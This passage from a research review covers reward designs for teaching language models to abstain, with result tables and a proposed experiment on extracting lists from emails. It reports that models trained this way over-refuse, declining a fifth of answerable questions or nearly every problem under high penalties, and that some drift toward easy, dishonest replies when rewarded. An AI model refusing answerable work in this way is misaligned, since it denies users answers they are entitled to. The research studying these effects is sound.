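The training also seemed to carry over to factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of these, up from 9%. But all the answerable questions in the study were about maths, so it didn't test whether the model had also started to refuse factual questions that do have answers.

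Too large a share of unanswerable problems would make refusing everything pay best, because this reward has no extra penalty for a wrong refusal.

Some of the altered problems are also mislabelled. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand and found that about 87% of o3-mini's changes were correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's failed changes often left the problem answerable. A developer who uses a language model to remove the requests from emails could expect similar mistakes, and each request it missed would train the assistant to overlook a real one.

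### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reused the altered maths problems but split the reward, much as Yang, Ling and colleagues did for the reply "None". On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and correctly explaining what was missing earned another 0.7. A small language model checked the explanation against a reference. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and "I don't know" lost 1.

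They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples from many subjects, then trained it with this reward on a set of problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The table compares the resulting model with other versions on a test of about 2,900 questions.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: explained correctly as well |
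|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained with no penalty for a false "I don't know" | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Training that included unanswerable questions raised accuracy on answerable ones from 48.8% to 57.2%, and Liang and colleagues conclude that it preserves performance on them. The same training without unanswerable questions raised accuracy to 67.5%. By that comparison, learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about ten points, and the model that learned to abstain declined a fifth of the questions it should have answered. An assistant that answered "none" at the same rate would wrongly return an empty list for a fifth of the requests that have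 items to list.

The penalty for a false "I don't know" helped. Without it, the model declined more than a third of the answerable questions and was right less often than before training.

The second row suggests that training may add less than expected. The prompt in that row produced most of the improvement in refusals without any training, even though only one of its five examples was unanswerable.

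The first round of fine-tuning mainly improved the explanations. A version that skipped it still declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5% correctly. The fine-tuning examples and the test came from the same collections of questions, so the results may overstate the trained model's performance. On a separate multiple-choice test, its refusals of unanswerable questions rose less, from 30.0% to 40.1%, and false refusals rose from 15.3% to 16.8%.

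### Ranking abstention above a wrong answer

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong answer. Nobody has to label in advance which questions the model should decline.

They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), as most recent work on abstention does. The model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes the replies that earn more than the group's average reward more likely. Suppose a right reply earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. If one of eight replies is right, five are wrong and two say "I don't know", the average is −0.5, so abstaining is better than average and training encourages it. If five were right and one wrong, the average would be +0.5 and training would discourage abstaining. Training therefore encourages the model to abstain exactly when its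 wrong replies outnumber its right ones.

A two-valued reward subtracts 1 for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. The table shows the average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions, where the model was given retrieved documents to read.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning, with "I don't know" as the target | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
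| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With the three-valued reward, the model gave about 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 29 fewer wrong ones. Unlike Granite in the maths experiment, it became more accurate when it answered (70% instead of 52%), so it must have learned something about which questions to decline. Without retrieved documents, it gave 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones.

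#### Adjusting for difficulty

In TIAR, Pan and colleagues vary the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate p on the question. Their 1 − 2p rule does not change the break-even point between answering and abstaining, so any benefit must come from a better training signal.

The first attempt added the new reward for abstaining directly to GRPO, and average accuracy fell by 0.76 points. On a hard question, the higher reward for abstaining raises the group's average, so a rare right answer is less far above that average and training strengthens it less. TIAR avoids this by computing the usual scores first and then adding 1 − 2p only to the replies that abstain, where p is the share of the other replies that are right. With one right and five wrong replies, p is 1/6 and each "I don't know" gains 0.67.

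TIAR's improvement over TruthRL is hard to distinguish from chance. On *AbstentionBench*, TIAR had a higher F1 for abstaining than TruthRL on 17 of 31 question sets. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR declined 63.8% of the unanswerable word problems in one set, compared with 65.5% for TruthRL, and was slightly more accurate on the answerable ones (91.7% versus 90.3%). On questions with false assumptions, both declined 46.7%, and TIAR was slightly less accurate (48.4% versus 50.5%).

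Each result comes from a single training run of 20 steps on 656 questions. A run with 0.3 times the adjustment did worse than runs with the full adjustment or none, which suggests that the adjustment may not have caused the differences.

### When abstaining takes over

A penalty for wrong answers can be too high. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on school maths problems with several penalties above and below the model's break-even point of 2.34. A right answer scored 1 and "I don't know" scored 0. Before training, the model declined 2% of the 500 test problems.

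| Penalty for a wrong answer | Multiple of break-even | Accuracy at which answering pays | Problems declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which a careful model would have kept answering. At penalties below break-even, it still answered most of the problems it was likely to get wrong. Training mostly changed how often the model answered and taught it much less about which problems to answer.

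The run at 1.25 times break-even was the most selective. It declined 11% of the problems that the untrained model had solved in five or fewer of eight attempts, and 1% of the others.

#### Why timing matters

By the formula, the model should also have stopped answering at 1.25 times break-even, because it started with 70% accuracy and needed 75%. It continued because training raised its accuracy past 75% within 40 steps, while it was still answering. At four times break-even, accuracy on the problems it answered reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs, below the required 90%. The model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80, so it had no more chance to practise.

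Bottman and Oblomkov studied this race more closely with logic puzzles. The model receives facts and rules and must answer whether a conclusion follows from them. Answering yes earns a reward of b, even without a valid proof. Answering no earns r, but only if the model also lists everything that does follow and a checker accepts the list. A no is therefore close to a well-founded "none", since the model has to give the complete set to show that the conclusion isn't in it.

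The checker accepts such a list with probability p. On a puzzle whose conclusion does not follow, the honest reply earns more reward on average when pr/b is above 1. To test whether improvement during training could make a run succeed even if pr/b started below 1, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that ignored the model's list and rewarded honest replies at random. Both gave honest replies the same average reward at the start.

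At pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with the checker became less honest at first, then recovered and ended with honest replies to 68–85% of these puzzles. All four runs with the lottery ended at 1% or less. The checker rewarded only valid lists, so the model got better at writing them. Its success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which raised pr/b above 1. At 0.80, with or without the checker, honest replies disappeared before the model had improved enough.

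#### The pull of the other examples

Puzzles whose conclusion really does follow complicate this. On those, the easy reply is correct, and training that strengthens it there also strengthens it where it is false. Bottman and Oblomkov derive an approximate condition for a training step to increase honesty:

p̃r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward puzzles where the model still gives both replies, and κ is the pull from puzzles where the easy reply is right. This pull is strong at first and fades once the model answers those puzzles consistently.

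A run can therefore get worse before it gets better even if the reward is high enough. In puzzle runs that started at pr/b = 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then returned to at least 94%. With code at 1.25, one model's detection of buggy programs fell to 0% before climbing to 39% by step 100, so a developer who checked only at step 30 would have abandoned the run.

Removing the other examples gets rid of the dip but causes a worse problem. In one run, the researchers trained the code model on buggy programs alone. By step 10 it called 92% of buggy test programs buggy, compared with 26% in the mixed run. By step 30 it called every correct program buggy too. Similarly, training only on emails with no requests would probably produce a model that answers "none" to every email.

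Too large a reward did similar damage. At pr/b = 3, two code models recognised 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74%.

#### Starting with an easier reward

These results suggest starting with a reward that makes honest attempts clearly worthwhile, and lowering it once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on a harder set of puzzles. They first rewarded only valid proofs and lists, then switched to a reward that was too low for the original model. The model gave honest replies at least 67% of the time in all three runs. When they used the lower reward from the start, the share of honest replies fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

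For abstention, the equivalent would be a penalty for wrong answers that starts small and rises with the model's accuracy. Nobody has shown that this works for lists. The experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters and runs of at most 200 steps, and two runs with the same settings could end very differently near the threshold.

The models that had stopped giving honest replies could still tell the puzzles apart. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to separate conclusions that follow from those that do not. When they applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models, it still ranked a random pair of puzzles correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

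### Leaving the decision outside the model

If that information is still present in the model's activity, a developer can use it directly instead of training the model to abstain. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only to answer correctly, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A separate program then scored the confidence of each answer and withheld those below a threshold.

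They compared this method, called TAPS, with three kinds of abstention training on three models and three sets of factual questions. A model can lower its error rate simply by declining more questions, so they set the threshold so that both methods answered the same share. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity gave the best all-round confidence score.

| Abstention training | Errors among its answers | Errors with TAPS at the same share |
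|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, standard reward | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, which adjusts its rewards during training | 32.0% | 22.6% |

TAPS's advantage over TruthRL was small and came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TAPS did slightly worse on average.

When TruthRL declined a question, the original model would have got it wrong 84.3% of the time. A method with no extra training did about as well (84.6%) by asking the original model each question several times and withholding the answer when the replies differed in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that it answered more questions correctly, which ordinary accuracy training also achieves.

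A threshold is also easier to adjust than a reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. Granite, by contrast, went from never abstaining to always abstaining over a similar range. Granite may have been more sensitive because its accuracy was near the break-even point on multiple-choice questions, where it could often guess. If a model is either very likely or very unlikely to answer a question correctly, moving the threshold rarely changes whether it answers.

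A developer can score each entry in a list for confidence and delete the doubtful ones. The threshold could be strict for a database and lenient for a reviewer who checks every entry. However, this filter cannot restore items that the model missed, and the claim "none" would need its own confidence score.

### An experiment on lists

All of this evidence comes from tasks with one answer or verdict, so a method for training models on lists has to be extrapolated from them. Yang, Ling and colleagues came a little closer to lists with the image model they trained to reply "None", but it searched for one described object at a time.

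A direct test could start with emails, job adverts and similar documents whose answer keys people have checked. About a quarter of the training documents would have no items to list, and the rest would have from one to ten or more. Half of the empty documents would each be paired with a document that differs by a single sentence. The requests would state no number, the right number, or a number that is too low or too high. The instructions would need to tell the model to list every item, whatever number the request states, so that the answer key is fair.

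The experiment needs several versions of the same model, trained for the same number of steps:

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No training, with one empty example among five in the prompt | Whether training adds anything |
| Training only on documents with items | Whether empty documents are necessary |
| Training on the full mix, with separate rewards for "none" and "I don't know" | How well the recipe works |
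| The same, without the penalty for a false "none" | Whether the penalty protects real items |
| The same mix, with the empty answer keys assigned at random | Whether the model learned to read or only to say "none" more often |
| Training only on documents with items, then a confidence filter | Whether the decision is better left outside the model |

#### Controls for false empty answers

The most informative test documents have exactly one item, because a single omission makes the list wrongly empty. Some should mention the item late or indirectly ("I still don't have the invoice"), since a model that has learned to stop looking too soon will miss those first. With about 1,000 one-item documents, a rise in false empty answers from 3% to 5% would be just over twice the standard error, but with only 100, it could easily go unnoticed.

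For matched pairs, the model should get credit only if it handles both documents correctly. A model that always replies "none" would get one document right in each pair and so earn no credit. The test also needs unedited documents with nothing to list, because the model may have learned to recognise the editing. It should include at least one kind of list that was absent from training.

For longer lists, the tester should separately record which correct items the model listed reliably before training and count how many it omits afterwards. Bottman and Oblomkov did this with problems the model had solved in all eight attempts. An average over all items could hide the loss if training also helped the model find new correct items.

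The tester should run each version at least three times and measure false empty answers every 20 steps, so that a temporary dip isn't mistaken for a collapse. The versions will also differ in how often they answer "none". If one has an adjustable threshold, the tester should set it so that both versions give false empty answers at the same rate, then compare how much each pads its lists.

The random answer keys are the strictest control. If the model trained on them pads its lists as rarely as the model trained on the full mix, and gives no more false empty answers, then the model learned nothing about reading from the empty documents.
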